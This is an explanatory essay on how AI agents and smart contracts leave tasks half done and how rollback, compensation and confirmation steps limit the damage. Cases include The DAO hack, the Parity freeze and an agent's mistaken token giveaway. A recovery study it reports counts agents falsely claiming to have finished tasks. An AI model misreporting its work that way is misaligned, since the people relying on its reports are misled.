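On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, a transaction either completes in full or changes nothing, apart from charging a fee and recording the failed attempt. If a program makes five changes and the sixth fails, the network discards all five. Engineers call such a transaction *atomic*. A blockchain can guarantee this across several businesses at once, while a bank's database can guarantee it only for the bank's own accounts.

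Suppose the airline, the hotel and the car company all sold their bookings on Ethereum. The traveller's agent could put the three purchases into one transaction, so that if no car was available, the flight and room purchases would fail too. The traveller would lose only the transaction fee and wouldn't be left with a half-booked trip. Travel companies rarely sell this way.

Blockchains also deal fairly well with lost replies. Each transaction from an Ethereum account carries a sequence number, and the network executes only one transaction with each number. The number therefore works like an idempotency key, and an agent that resends a payment under the same number can't pay twice, though it can if it uses the next number. On Solana, another blockchain, an ordinary transaction expires after about a minute. An agent can wait that long and check the ledger, and if the original payment isn't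 there, it won't go through later. Li found that few services publish this kind of guarantee.

All of this applies only to a single transaction on a single chain. A task can still end up half done within a program whose steps are in the wrong order, between two transactions, or between the chain and the outside world, and people have lost a lot of money in each of these ways.

### A withdrawal that restarted before it finished

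The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum without managers. In the spring of 2016, investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million, and they were to vote on how to spend it. A member who wanted to leave could "split" from the fund and take her share to a new one. The split program worked in this order:

1. calculate the member's share from her recorded balance;
2. move that much ether to the new fund;
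3. pay her any reward she was owed;
4. set her balance to zero.

The flaw was in the third step. On Ethereum, a payment to an address that holds a program can also run that program. On June 17, an attacker requested a split and had the reward paid to a program he had written, which responded by requesting another split. The first split hadn't reached step four, so The DAO's records still showed his full balance, and the fund paid out his share again. If his share had been 100 ether, three rounds would have gone like this.

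| What happens | Recorded balance | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO pays the first split | 100 | 100 |
| The attacker's program requests a second split | 100 | 200 |
| It requests a third | 100 | 300 |
| It stops, and The DAO finishes all three splits | 0 | 300 |

In the real attack, each transaction repeated the split about 30 times. To get around the last row, the attacker moved his membership tokens to a second account just before the splits finished, so The DAO set an empty account to zero. He then moved the tokens back and started again. In all he took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, or roughly a third of the fund.

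Ethereum's guarantee held, since every one of these transactions ran to its end. The DAO lacked what database engineers call *isolation*, which stops one operation from acting on the unfinished results of another. A bank's database can provide both the guarantee and isolation, but on Ethereum the programmer has to ensure isolation by putting the steps in the right order.

Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published the same day, pointed out that the flaw was already well known and that a security audit of Ethereum had identified it. The DAO's developers had just prepared a fix for the function that paid rewards, but it wouldn't have been enough, because the split function that called that function still updated the balance last. Reviewers who checked one function at a time could easily miss this. Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016) advised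 that a program should avoid calling outside programs, or should do so only as its last step.

#### The fork

The DAO's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether from his new fund for at least 27 days. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining money out of his reach (Fortune, 2016).

The only way to get the rest back was a *hard fork*, a change to the network's rules that takes effect only for the computers that adopt it. The Ethereum Foundation, which supported the network's development, could not impose one. In *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), the foundation told users that neither it nor any other single body could decide whether to fork, and that "no decision is the right one".

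The fork went ahead on July 20. Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had secured, to a recovery program from which The DAO's members could collect their money. About 85% of miners, the operators whose computers added new transactions to the chain, adopted the fork.

The fork left the attacker's transactions in Ethereum's history, although Fortune called it a "full rollback". It took the money away from him through a later entry that no ordinary transaction could have made. A minority refused to adopt the change and kept the original ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had his 3.6 million coins. In their declaration of independence, its supporters described the blockchain as "absolute truth".

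### Unfinished business between transactions

Many purchases on Ethereum take two transactions. In the first, the buyer gives an exchange's program permission to take a certain amount of her money, and in the second she makes the trade. If her agent crashes in between, she has bought nothing, but the permission stays open until someone cancels it. If the exchange's program later turns out to have a flaw, a thief may be able to use that permission to take up to that amount from her account.

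A deal across two blockchains can't be atomic in the same way, because neither chain can cancel an entry on the other. Programmers approximate it with locks and deadlines. Suppose a firm's agent wants to swap 20 ether for a trader's one bitcoin. The trader chooses a secret number and locks her bitcoin so that the agent can claim it with that number within 48 hours. The agent locks the 20 ether so that the trader can claim it within 24 hours, but only by publishing the number. Once she does, the agent can use it to collect the bitcoin. If she never does, both sides get their own money back.

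This works as long as both sides stay online. If the agent crashes after it locks the ether and stays down for two days, the trader can take the ether before her deadline and recover her bitcoin after the agent's deadline to claim it has passed. If she does both, the firm loses 20 ether and gets nothing in return, even though both chains worked correctly.

#### The Parity wallets

A much larger loss occurred because nobody completed a setup step. Parity Technologies, a software company, offered an Ethereum wallet that required several owners to approve a payment. To save on fees, hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared program, the library, for the code that moved money. Parity put a new version on the blockchain in July 2017, after thieves exploited an earlier one.

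The library was itself built like a wallet, and a wallet needs a second transaction to record who owns it. Parity never sent that transaction for the library. A contributor had recommended sending it in August, but the company saw the suggestion as a minor convenience and left it for a later update.

On November 6, a user called devops199 sent the missing transaction and became the library's owner. This let him run a function that deleted the library. He later said he had done it by accident. The deletion left 587 wallets without any code for moving money. They held about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million. The owners can still see their ether on the ledger, but they can't spend it.

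Nobody got the money here, unlike in The DAO, where it went to someone who shouldn't have had it, so a reversal would have taken nothing from anyone. The network still never made the change. In April 2018, a proposal to restore the library went to an informal vote weighted by how much ether each voter held, and about 55% of the ether that took part was against it.

Size may explain the difference. The DAO held about a seventh of all the ether in existence, while the frozen wallets held about half of one percent. Opponents also feared that a second rescue would make rescues routine. A user whose agent sends $620 to the wrong address has no chance of getting a fork to recover it.

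### What the chain can't see

A blockchain records only what happens on it. If the traveller's agent pays a hotel on Ethereum and the hotel's booking system then crashes, the payment is complete but no room is booked. A smart contract can hold the money until a data service, known as an *oracle*, reports that the hotel has confirmed. But the contract can't check whether the report is true, so it will also pay out on a false one.

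The agent also runs outside the blockchain. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $450,000 instead of the intended $300 or so. Its developer, Nik Pash (pashpashpash), explained the fault in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

Pash had built the agent on OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents, and given it a Twitter account and a wallet with $50,000 of cryptocurrency. He told it to do whatever it liked. Strangers soon created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly chose some of the people who begged it for money online, bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, and sent them the tokens with a mocking comment.

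Then the agent produced a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider rejected the conversation, and kept rejecting it because the bad call was now part of the history. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to a file before it shortens a long conversation. But this conversation had crashed, so that step never ran, and Pash had to start a new conversation.

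The agent's files survived, including its notes on its own personality. At Pash's suggestion, it read its old messages and learned that it usually bought tokens and gave them to beggars. It didn't learn that it already owned 52 million tokens, because it had never written that down.

Soon a man asked for 4 solana, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and checked its balance only afterwards. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed this was what it had just bought, and sent him everything. At the time, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, so he got roughly 1,500 times the intended gift.

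The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, puts the loss at $441,000 and attributes it to a misreading of the request. In Pash's account, the agent understood the request well enough but was wrong about its own wallet. This account is more convincing because Pash had the logs and it explains where the number came from.

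None of the faults in Li's tests occurred here. The agent sent one transfer with a valid signature, the network executed it once, and the right person received it. An idempotency key wouldn't have helped, because the transfer was not repeated. The half-finished process was the crash recovery, which restored the agent's habits but not its accounts. The agent could have avoided the loss by checking the balance before the purchase as well as after it, and sending only the difference.

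### Could the owner get the tokens back?

Pash mentions no attempt to recover the tokens. The publicity brought in so many trading fees that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. But another owner might want to sue.

Contract rules on mistake don't fit well because the transfer was a gift, so there was no bargain to set aside. A better basis is *restitution*, the law that requires people to return benefits they have no right to keep. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment, a person can reverse a transfer he made only because of a mistake, unless he bears the risk of that mistake. Carelessness alone doesn't put the risk on him.

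Pash would first have to show that somebody was mistaken. He didn't know about the transfer until it was over, so a court might follow *Quoine v B2C2* and look at what he believed when he restarted the agent. He seems to have assumed that the agent had caught up on everything that mattered, but it hadn't.

In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court explained that under English law, forgetting something is not in itself a mistake, but it can lead to a false belief that is one. If a court treated the agent's records like a person's memory, the missing entry would count as forgetting, and the agent's conclusion that it had just bought 52 million tokens would be the mistake.

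The question of risk is harder for Pash, because here too a person who knowingly acts on incomplete information usually bears the risk. The recipient would point out that Pash let the agent use the money as it chose, and that he wrote afterwards that he had known how restarts affect an agent's memory. An ordinary customer who had never heard of such problems would have a better case.

The recipient's position also has weaknesses. He asked for $320, so he had good reason to suspect an error when he received about 1,400 times as much. Someone who spends a mistaken payment in good faith often doesn't have to repay what he spent, but that defence isn't available if he knew about the mistake. The recipient might answer that the gift was in character, since the agent was famous for giving money to strangers and had recently read a book on why excess wealth must be squandered. If he made up the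 story about his uncle, as Pash thought, he obtained even the intended $300 by deceit.

Courts do order people to return money they receive by mistake. In *Foris GFS Australia v Manivel* (2022), the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com meant to refund a customer A$100, but an employee typed an account number into the amount field and the company sent A$10.47 million. The company didn't notice for seven months. The Supreme Court of Victoria ordered repayment, including the sale of a house bought with the money. The main recipient hadn't defended the claim, so the court didn't test the arguments above. The money had also gone to a bank account whose owner was easy to find.

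A court can't reverse the entry on the ledger, but it can order the person who received the tokens to send them back, although the owner of a blockchain address may be anonymous. It can also order an exchange to freeze the tokens if they end up there. The original owner should probably ask for the tokens rather than $450,000. That figure is 52 million tokens multiplied by the latest price, and selling 5% of a token's supply at once would probably bring in much less.

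### Is the code the whole agreement?

A more radical objection to any such claim is that two sides who chose to deal through a program may have agreed to whatever it does. Supporters of this view summarize it as "code is law".

The DAO came close to treating its code as the whole agreement. According to its website, the code contained the fund's terms, and no plain-English explanation could change them. The day after the attack, someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter relying on those terms. He wrote that he had read the code and used a feature that rewarded members for splitting from the fund. By this reasoning, the fork took away money he had earned under the rules.

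The argument has some merit, because people use smart contracts partly so that nobody can reinterpret a deal later, and a court that looks behind the code takes away some of that certainty. But it requires a strange reading of what The DAO's investors agreed to, since none of them thought that one member could withdraw his share 30 times. Written contracts often state that they contain the whole agreement, yet courts still apply the law of fraud and mistake to them, and it is hard to see why courts should exempt programs.

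The Law Commission of England and Wales, the official body that proposes law reforms, considered the question in its 2021 advice to the government, *Smart legal contracts*. It concluded that existing contract law could cope, and it divided smart contracts by the role of the code:

- The parties have an ordinary written contract, and the code only carries it out. If the code does something else, it has performed the contract wrongly.
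- Some terms are in words and some in code, and the parties should state which prevail if they conflict.
- The code contains all the terms. A court would ask what a reasonable person who understood code would take them to mean.

Even in the last case, the meaning of the code can differ from what happens when it runs, for example because of a bug. The Commission also accepted that a court may be unable to undo a blockchain transaction. The court can, however, get much the same result by ordering the parties to make a second transaction that reverses the effect of the first.

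Most purchases by an agent would belong in the first group. If the traveller's hotel has terms on its website and uses a smart contract only to collect the $540, she can still claim for breach when the payment goes through but she gets no room.

American law is less settled. Arizona amended its version of UETA in 2017 so that a court can't refuse to enforce a contract just because it contains a smart-contract term. The amendment allows code to be a contract term but doesn't make it the only term. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that some smart contracts aren't contracts. The case concerned sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Nobody could alter, own or control the programs, so the court found no second party for a user to contract with. If an agent loses money to such a program, its principal may have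 nobody to sue for breach.

The "code is law" argument has had one notable success. In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token on Mango Markets, an exchange run by smart contracts, and borrowed about $110 million of other people's deposits against it. A jury convicted him of fraud, but in May 2025 the trial judge threw out the convictions. On the wire fraud charge, he found that Eisenberg hadn't lied to anyone, partly because Mango, whose code had allowed the loan, had no terms that restricted borrowing or required repayment. But this was a criminal case, in which prosecutors had to prove a false statement beyond reasonable doubt, and a claim in restitution doesn't require a false statement.

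### A European rule on stopping smart contracts

Courts can only deal with a smart contract after it has done harm. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires some smart contracts to include functions that can end or interrupt their operation, in particular "to avoid future accidental executions". The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the other main requirements as access controls, an archive of the code and its transactions, and consistency with the agreement that the smart contract carries out.

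The article covers only smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, such as one under which a car maker gives a repair firm access to vehicle data for a fee. It wouldn't have applied to The DAO, the Parity wallets or Lobstar Wilde's transfer, and wouldn't apply to a hotel booking.

Article 36 may not last long either. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, repeats the Commission's reasons. It says that terms such as "robustness" have no agreed definition or technical standard, and that a duty to include a stop mechanism may be impossible to meet on a public blockchain, whose records nobody can change.

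Nobody can rewrite a public blockchain's past entries, but programmers can easily write a smart contract that an authorised person can pause, and many do. The drawback is that users then have to trust that person, which is often what they chose a blockchain to avoid.

Brando Benifei, rapporteur for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, opposed the deletion in the *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), also from June. He accepted that the article was unclear but argued that removing it would leave automated data sharing without minimum safeguards.

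The Omnibus had not changed anything by late October, so Article 36 was still in force. The member states had agreed on their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but Parliament still had to settle its own before negotiations could begin (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, October 22).

A wider version of the rule would help with only some of these failures. A pause function could have limited the loss at The DAO, where the attack went on for hours. It would not have helped Lobstar Wilde's owner, whose tokens left in a single transfer. In the Parity case, the library's shutdown function caused the loss, because Parity had left it open to anyone who claimed to be the owner.

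## Rollback: staging, compensation and commit rules

Travel companies rarely sell through smart contracts, so the traveller's agent can't put all three bookings into one blockchain transaction. It could ask the companies to agree before any of them commits, cancel the earlier bookings if a later one fails, or delay the purchases it can't cancel. Database engineers developed most of these methods long before AI agents existed.

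### Getting everyone to agree first

A single database can roll back a failed transaction cleanly because it locks the changed records until the transaction ends, so no other program can act on them before then.

*Two-phase commit* extends this to several databases. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) sets out the steps. A coordinator asks every participant whether it can commit. A participant that votes yes can't withdraw its vote, and waits in a "prepared" state. If every participant votes yes, the coordinator tells them all to commit. If any participant votes no or fails, it tells them all to abort. In the trip, the airline would hold a seat and vote yes, the hotel would hold a room and vote yes, and the car company would vote no. The coordinator would then abort the transaction, and nobody would charge the traveller.

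If the coordinator fails after the vote, the airline can neither release the seat nor complete the sale, because it has promised to sell the seat if told to. Gray and Lamport's *Consensus on Transaction Commit* replaces the single coordinator with a group of 2*F* + 1, which can still reach a decision as long as *F* + 1 of them are working. A group of three can therefore lose one.

Services still have to wait for one another. In *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) don't expect outside services to support this kind of commit soon, because holding locks while the others decide slows a service down. An airline also has a commercial reason to refuse, because strangers' programs could tie up its seats without paying by starting bookings and never finishing them.

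### Sagas and compensating actions

Even within a single database, long transactions delayed shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a *saga*, a series of smaller transactions that each commit separately. Either the whole series completes, or the system runs *compensating transactions* to make up for the part that did.

Each step *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ has a matching compensation *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ to *C*₁, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has added an airport transfer to a hotel booking should cancel the transfer before the room.

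A compensation can't simply restore the old values, because other people may have acted in the meantime. Stonebraker and colleagues illustrate this with pay rises. If one program raises a weekly wage of $1,000 by 10% and another then adds $5, the wage becomes $1,105. Restoring $1,000 would wipe out the $5, and dividing by 1.1 would give about $1,004.55, which is also wrong. The correct wage is $1,005, which the program can work out only if it has information about what happened in between.

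A saga also has to survive a crash. The agent in the original story crashed before its last step, so it couldn't have cancelled anything either. According to Stonebraker and colleagues, many developers can write and test a saga, but few can make it work correctly when the server goes down. Their remedy is *durable execution*, in which the platform records each finished step and resumes after the last one when it restarts. They estimate that error handling makes up 90% of such an application.

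### Which booking should come last

The cost of unwinding a saga depends on the order of its steps. Suppose the car company clearly refuses the booking after the agent has bought the $620 flight and the $540 room. If the agent unwinds everything, the traveller loses the whole fare and pays the hotel's $90 cancellation fee, a total of $710.

Now suppose the agent books the hotel, then tries the car, and leaves the nonrefundable flight until last. When it finds that no car is available, it hasn't yet bought the flight. It cancels the room, and the traveller loses $90.

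The table shows the loss for each leg that might fail, assuming that the car can be cancelled for free.

| Leg that fails | Order: flight, hotel, car | Order: hotel, car, flight | Order: car, hotel, flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $0 | $90 | $90 |
| Hotel | $620 | $0 | $0 |
| Car | $710 | $90 | $0 |

The general rule is to start with the steps that are easiest to undo and finish with the one that nobody can undo. Stonebraker and colleagues require the irreversible step to come last. They give the example of a cash drawer, where no program can put the money back once the drawer has paid it out.

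The rule has an exception when the irreversible step is also the one most likely to fail. Let *p* be the chance that a step fails and *c* the cost of undoing it once it has succeeded. If the agent books step A before step B, it has to undo A whenever A succeeds and B fails, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*ᴬ) × *p*ᴮ × *c*ᴬ. Comparing this with the cost of the opposite order shows that the agent should sort its steps by *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*, from lowest to highest. This assumes that failures are independent and that the agent undoes every completed step if any step fails.

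If the flight booking fails 5% of the time and the hotel booking 2%, booking the flight first costs $11.78 on average and booking the hotel first costs $4.41. If the flight is nearly full and its chance of failure is 50%, booking the hotel first costs $44.10 on average, because the agent often has to cancel the room, while booking the flight first costs $6.20. A traveller who can't afford to lose $620 might still want the hotel booked first. Checking for seats beforehand usually makes the choice easier, although the last seat can sell while the agent is booking the room.

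Unwinding may also be the wrong response. Stonebraker and colleagues let a program try an alternative step before it backs out. If the agent has already bought the flight and can rent a car from another company for $260, the trip comes to $1,420. That is within the traveller's limit and much better than losing $710.

### Holds that expire

Only one booking can be last. If the hotel room were non-refundable too, no order would protect the traveller completely.

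*Try-confirm-cancel* avoids this problem if the companies cooperate. In the "try" step, each company temporarily reserves what the agent requested but doesn't yet sell it. If every reservation succeeds, the agent confirms them all. If one fails, it cancels the rest or lets them expire. Card payments already work similarly, with a hold that the merchant later captures or releases.

The time limit on holds makes them easier for a company to accept than two-phase commit. If the agent crashes before confirming anything, the airline gets its seat back when the hold runs out, and the traveller owes nothing. But if the agent crashes after confirming the flight, the hotel's hold may expire before it restarts. The agent therefore has to save its decision before the first confirmation, and the holds have to last long enough for it to restart and finish.

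A traveller's software can't create these holds by itself. Some airlines will hold a seat for a day, but most web services and email systems don't offer holds.

### Atomix: sorting the steps by how they can be undone

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides when each action becomes final. Their example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a hire car, then sends a confirmation email. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that states what the tool affects, what kind of effect it has, and how to recognise a repeated request.

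| Kind of effect | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps for a fee | Hotel reservation | The tool runs at once | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix writes the file | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Email or money transfer | Atomix holds the call back | Atomix makes the call | Atomix deletes the unsent call |

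When all the calls in a task have finished or been queued, the orchestrator (the software that runs the agents) *seals* the transaction so that nothing more can be added. If a tool then reports a new effect, Atomix aborts the whole transaction, since it can't safely settle a list of effects that is still growing.

A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Atomix numbers the work in order, and *e*(*T*) is the highest number attached to anything that transaction *T* read or changed. Each resource *r*, such as a particular hotel booking, has a counter called its *frontier*. The orchestrator may raise the frontier to a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches the resource has finished. *T* can commit when

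frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it read or changed.

Suppose transaction 7 cancels a hotel booking and transaction 8 tries to change the booking's dates. Transaction 8 has to wait for 7. Atomix then checks whether anything 8 read has changed since. The booking no longer exists, so Atomix aborts 8 and the agent tries again with current information.

If a transaction aborts, Atomix drops everything it was holding back and compensates the reversible steps in reverse order of dependency. It labels the abort "clean" if every compensation worked and "unresolved" if, for example, a cancellation failed or left a fee to pay.

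In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, the flight is a refundable hold, but the traveller's $620 fare isn't refundable, so a carefully written adapter would mark it as irreversible. Atomix would then buy the flight only after the hotel and car had succeeded, even if the agent had asked for the flight first. But the agent would get a message that the purchase is queued instead of a ticket number, so it couldn't use the ticket in a later step, and the fare may change before the purchase goes through.

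### How well it worked

The main test used simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each tool call had a fixed chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply. A "clean success" meant the agent finished the task and left no duplicates or unresolved compensations. In a separate test, the agent tried to send 500 emails it should have withheld because the transaction was going to abort.

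| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No safeguard | 27% | 0% | 500 |

*Checkpoint replay* saves the program's state and, after a fault, reruns the program from the last save. At the 30% fault rate it was statistically tied with Atomix, with 16 successes in 30 tasks against 17. The other methods, including three that the table leaves out, had success rates between 0% and 7%. Checkpoint replay and Atomix were also tied in a larger run of 114 trials at the lower fault rate.

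Replaying a step can send its email again, whereas Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones in a matching test. Try-confirm-cancel handled emails just as well but needed about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

The 57% is less impressive than it looks beside the single-digit results. Each method was tested on only 30 tasks at each fault rate, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 37% and 75%. A 30% chance of a fault on every call is also far higher than the fault rate of most real services. When faults came in bursts and affected about 12% of calls overall, Atomix completed 67% of tasks cleanly, compared with 60% for an agent with no safeguard. The rival methods were the researchers' own versions, not commercial products.

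The benefit also depended on the type of fault. When the only faults were errors that arrived after an action had taken effect, Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks and the unprotected agent in 30%. When the only fault was double delivery, the unprotected agent did slightly better, succeeding in 73% of tasks compared with 67% for Atomix.

#### What has to be true

Atomix can hold back only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can also open a browser and click "buy", that purchase bypasses Atomix. The adapters must also describe each tool's effects correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the type of effect in one test, Atomix failed to hold back 17 irreversible actions in 200 trials. When an adapter described too narrowly what a tool affected, agents interfered with each other's work 66 times in 200. If an airline changes its refund rules, a correct effect label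 could become wrong even though nobody changed the software.

The orchestrator must also raise the frontiers at the right time. When the researchers made it raise them too early, all 200 trials committed out of order.

Even when set up correctly, Atomix doesn't check whether a task makes sense, so it would book the wrong week. In one test it committed all 22 invalid requests, then blocked all 22 after the researchers added a rule for recognising them. The prototype runs as a single process, and the paper doesn't claim that it prevents every duplicate when a system spread over several machines crashes.

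Finally, if a transaction contains two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release one before the other. If the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which action it released. No software on the agent's side can guarantee that both actions happen or neither does, because that would require the companies involved to agree to commit together.

### Checking the whole task, and remembering how to undo it

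Whether an action is harmless can depend on where its contents came from. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe an agent that reads a server log containing a password-like key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is routine, but together they may leak the key. Cordon tracks how each result feeds into later ones. Before it releases any pending action, it checks that trail, the agent's permissions and all the pending actions together.

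The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent broke the rules in all 45. Versions of existing defences, such as filters and sandboxes, stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around risks that span several steps, which is what Cordon checks for, so a perfect score was more likely here than elsewhere. Cordon can restore local files in about 4 milliseconds, but it can't restore anything outside the computer. Once it has released an action, it can only keep a record and help with compensation.

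*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) focuses on what an agent needs to remember to undo its work. The system stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and the links between bookings outside the language model, which tends to lose details in a long conversation. If a flight falls through, for example, the links show that the hotel at that destination must be cancelled but an unrelated booking can stay. Separate agents check each result, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to find its own mistakes.

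The paper's sample trip goes from San Francisco to Berlin, then Cologne, and back. The agent books the outbound flight first and the return flight last, so a problem with the return could force it to cancel four bookings, including an expensive one. The paper puts flights before hotels because the hotel dates depend on which flights are available, but the agent could settle the dates by searching, without buying anything. The experiments cover planning problems, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, and don't show how well the system cancels real bookings.

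*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that keeps failed attempts out of its working memory. The agent explores, acts and checks the result, and carries the result over to the next step only if it passes the check. On 104 data-analysis tasks, it scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code running on the same language model. In one group of tasks, letting failed attempts back into the memory and files cut the score from 90.0% to 78.3%.

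Forgetting a failed attempt is fine in analysis, where a failed calculation is just clutter. In a booking, a request that seems to have failed may still be in transit, and an agent that forgets it could easily order again. Sun and colleagues do keep a permanent log of the agent's actions, and a booking agent would have to check it before every retry.

A rule against every action the agent can't undo would block some useful ones, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar rule. Its software scores each planned sequence of actions from 0 to 1 by its least reversible step, with a lower score for steps that carry a fee, and refuses any sequence below 0.80. This helped four of six models on simulated airline tasks. But across three types of task it improved only 8 of 18 results, and the strongest model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

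### Recovering when nobody knows what happened

Rollback is easier when the agent knows which steps succeeded. When a request times out, as the car request did in the earlier example, even cancelling is risky. The agent might ask the car company to cancel, be told that no such booking exists, and cancel the hotel. If the original request then goes through, the traveller has a car booking but no hotel.

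*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent should do at this point. The agent can look for more evidence, wait, retry, carry on with other steps, compensate, or hand the problem to a person. The paper's software lists every situation that fits what the agent has seen and blocks any action that would cause a new violation in even one of them.

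Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each worked through 29 cases twice, once with a recommended next step from a planning program and once without. The evidence and the block on unsafe actions were the same both times. A completion counted as certified only if the evidence proved that the job was done and that no request still in transit could spoil it.

The agents achieved 30 certified completions out of 58 with the advice and 9 without it. They succeeded with the advice in every case where they succeeded without it. The advice also cut the unsafe actions they proposed from 317 to 123 and their false claims to have finished from 218 to 76.

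However, the planner had a complete list of the possible faults, including when a delayed request might take effect and how future attempts could turn out. It lacked only the identity of the fault that had occurred. A travel agent has no complete list for an airline's booking system, and if the real fault is missing from its list, the safety check may approve a harmful action.

It is also unclear whether the agents needed a planner. In a separate comparison without language models, a planner and a set of fixed rules each completed 28 of 37 cases. The planner took 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules. The researchers didn't test whether advice from the rules would have helped the models as much as advice from the planner. If it would, a developer could get most of the benefit from a short list of instructions about when to check, wait and retry.

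### A cancellation is a new legal act

The hotel booking was a valid contract, so the traveller owes the $90 fee even if the program reports that it has "rolled back" the booking. In law, the rollback was a separate, later act by the agent. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe compensation in software as a separate operation with its own permissions and ways of failing.

The agent therefore needs authority to cancel as well as to book. An instruction to arrange a trip probably covers cancelling a room a few seconds after booking it, if the traveller has made clear that she wants all three parts or none. It is much less likely to cover cancelling the room the next day, after she has seen the confirmation and arranged to meet a friend there. The hotel could still be entitled to rely on the later cancellation, since it came from the agent that made the booking. She would then have to book again,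 perhaps at a higher price.

A compensation can also arrive too late. If free cancellation ends at midnight and the agent restarts at one in the morning, a booking that was reversible when the agent made it no longer is. And if the hotel's reply to the cancellation gets lost, the agent doesn't know whether the cancellation went through, the same problem it had with the car.

Even a full refund doesn't undo every effect of a duplicate purchase. Suppose the traveller has $1,500 of credit left on her card and the agent buys the flight twice. The two tickets cost $1,240, so her bank declines the $540 hotel charge. The airline may return $620 the following week, but by then the hotel may be full. If she had paid from a bank account instead, the second charge might have caused an overdraft fee that the airline would have no duty to repay.

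Automatic cancellation could weaken her legal position. If she never authorised the agent to book a hotel, she may owe nothing. But if she knowingly lets it cancel under the hotel's terms and pay the $90, the hotel could argue that she ratified the booking.

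## Confirmation: when the agent should stop and ask

If an agent asks the traveller before it buys the flight, it may have nothing to roll back. Many shopping agents have a *confirmation step*, in which they show the user what they are about to buy and wait for her approval.

A confirmation request gives the principal a chance to notice that a hotel booking is for the wrong week. It also creates evidence that she agreed to the booking, which is much the same whether she read the screen carefully or tapped "approve" without paying attention.

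### Whom the screen protects

Suppose the agent has chosen a room from June 12, but the traveller wanted one from June 19. A confirmation screen shows the dates and the price of $540, and she approves the booking without noticing the mistake. Without that screen, she could have argued that the agent had no authority to book that week. She might also have had a right to avoid the booking under section 10(2) of UETA, if that section covers errors by a buyer's own agent. Her approval weakens the argument about authority, and she probably can't rely on section 10(2) because she had a chance to correct the dates. Her approval also makes the payment look authorised to her bank.

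Lawyers who advise on these products openly acknowledge this benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum lists confirmation prompts among the design choices that make a court less likely to undo a purchase after an error. Stern and Greenwood recommend that providers let customers review and correct each purchase, partly because a customer who could have corrected an error and didn't has arguably adopted the deal.

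The same screen can therefore protect the hotel more than the traveller. She avoids a bad booking only if she reads the screen carefully. Otherwise, she still gets the booking and loses some of her arguments against it.

The traveller's approval should count only for what the screen showed her. If it read "Book this trip for $1,370?" and left out the dates, she had no real opportunity to correct the dates and knew too little to ratify the booking. Three people approved Citibank's $900 million payment on a screen that didn't show the amount. At a minimum, the traveller needs to see the total with all fees, the refund terms, what the agent has already done and what is still uncertain.

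### Three places to ask

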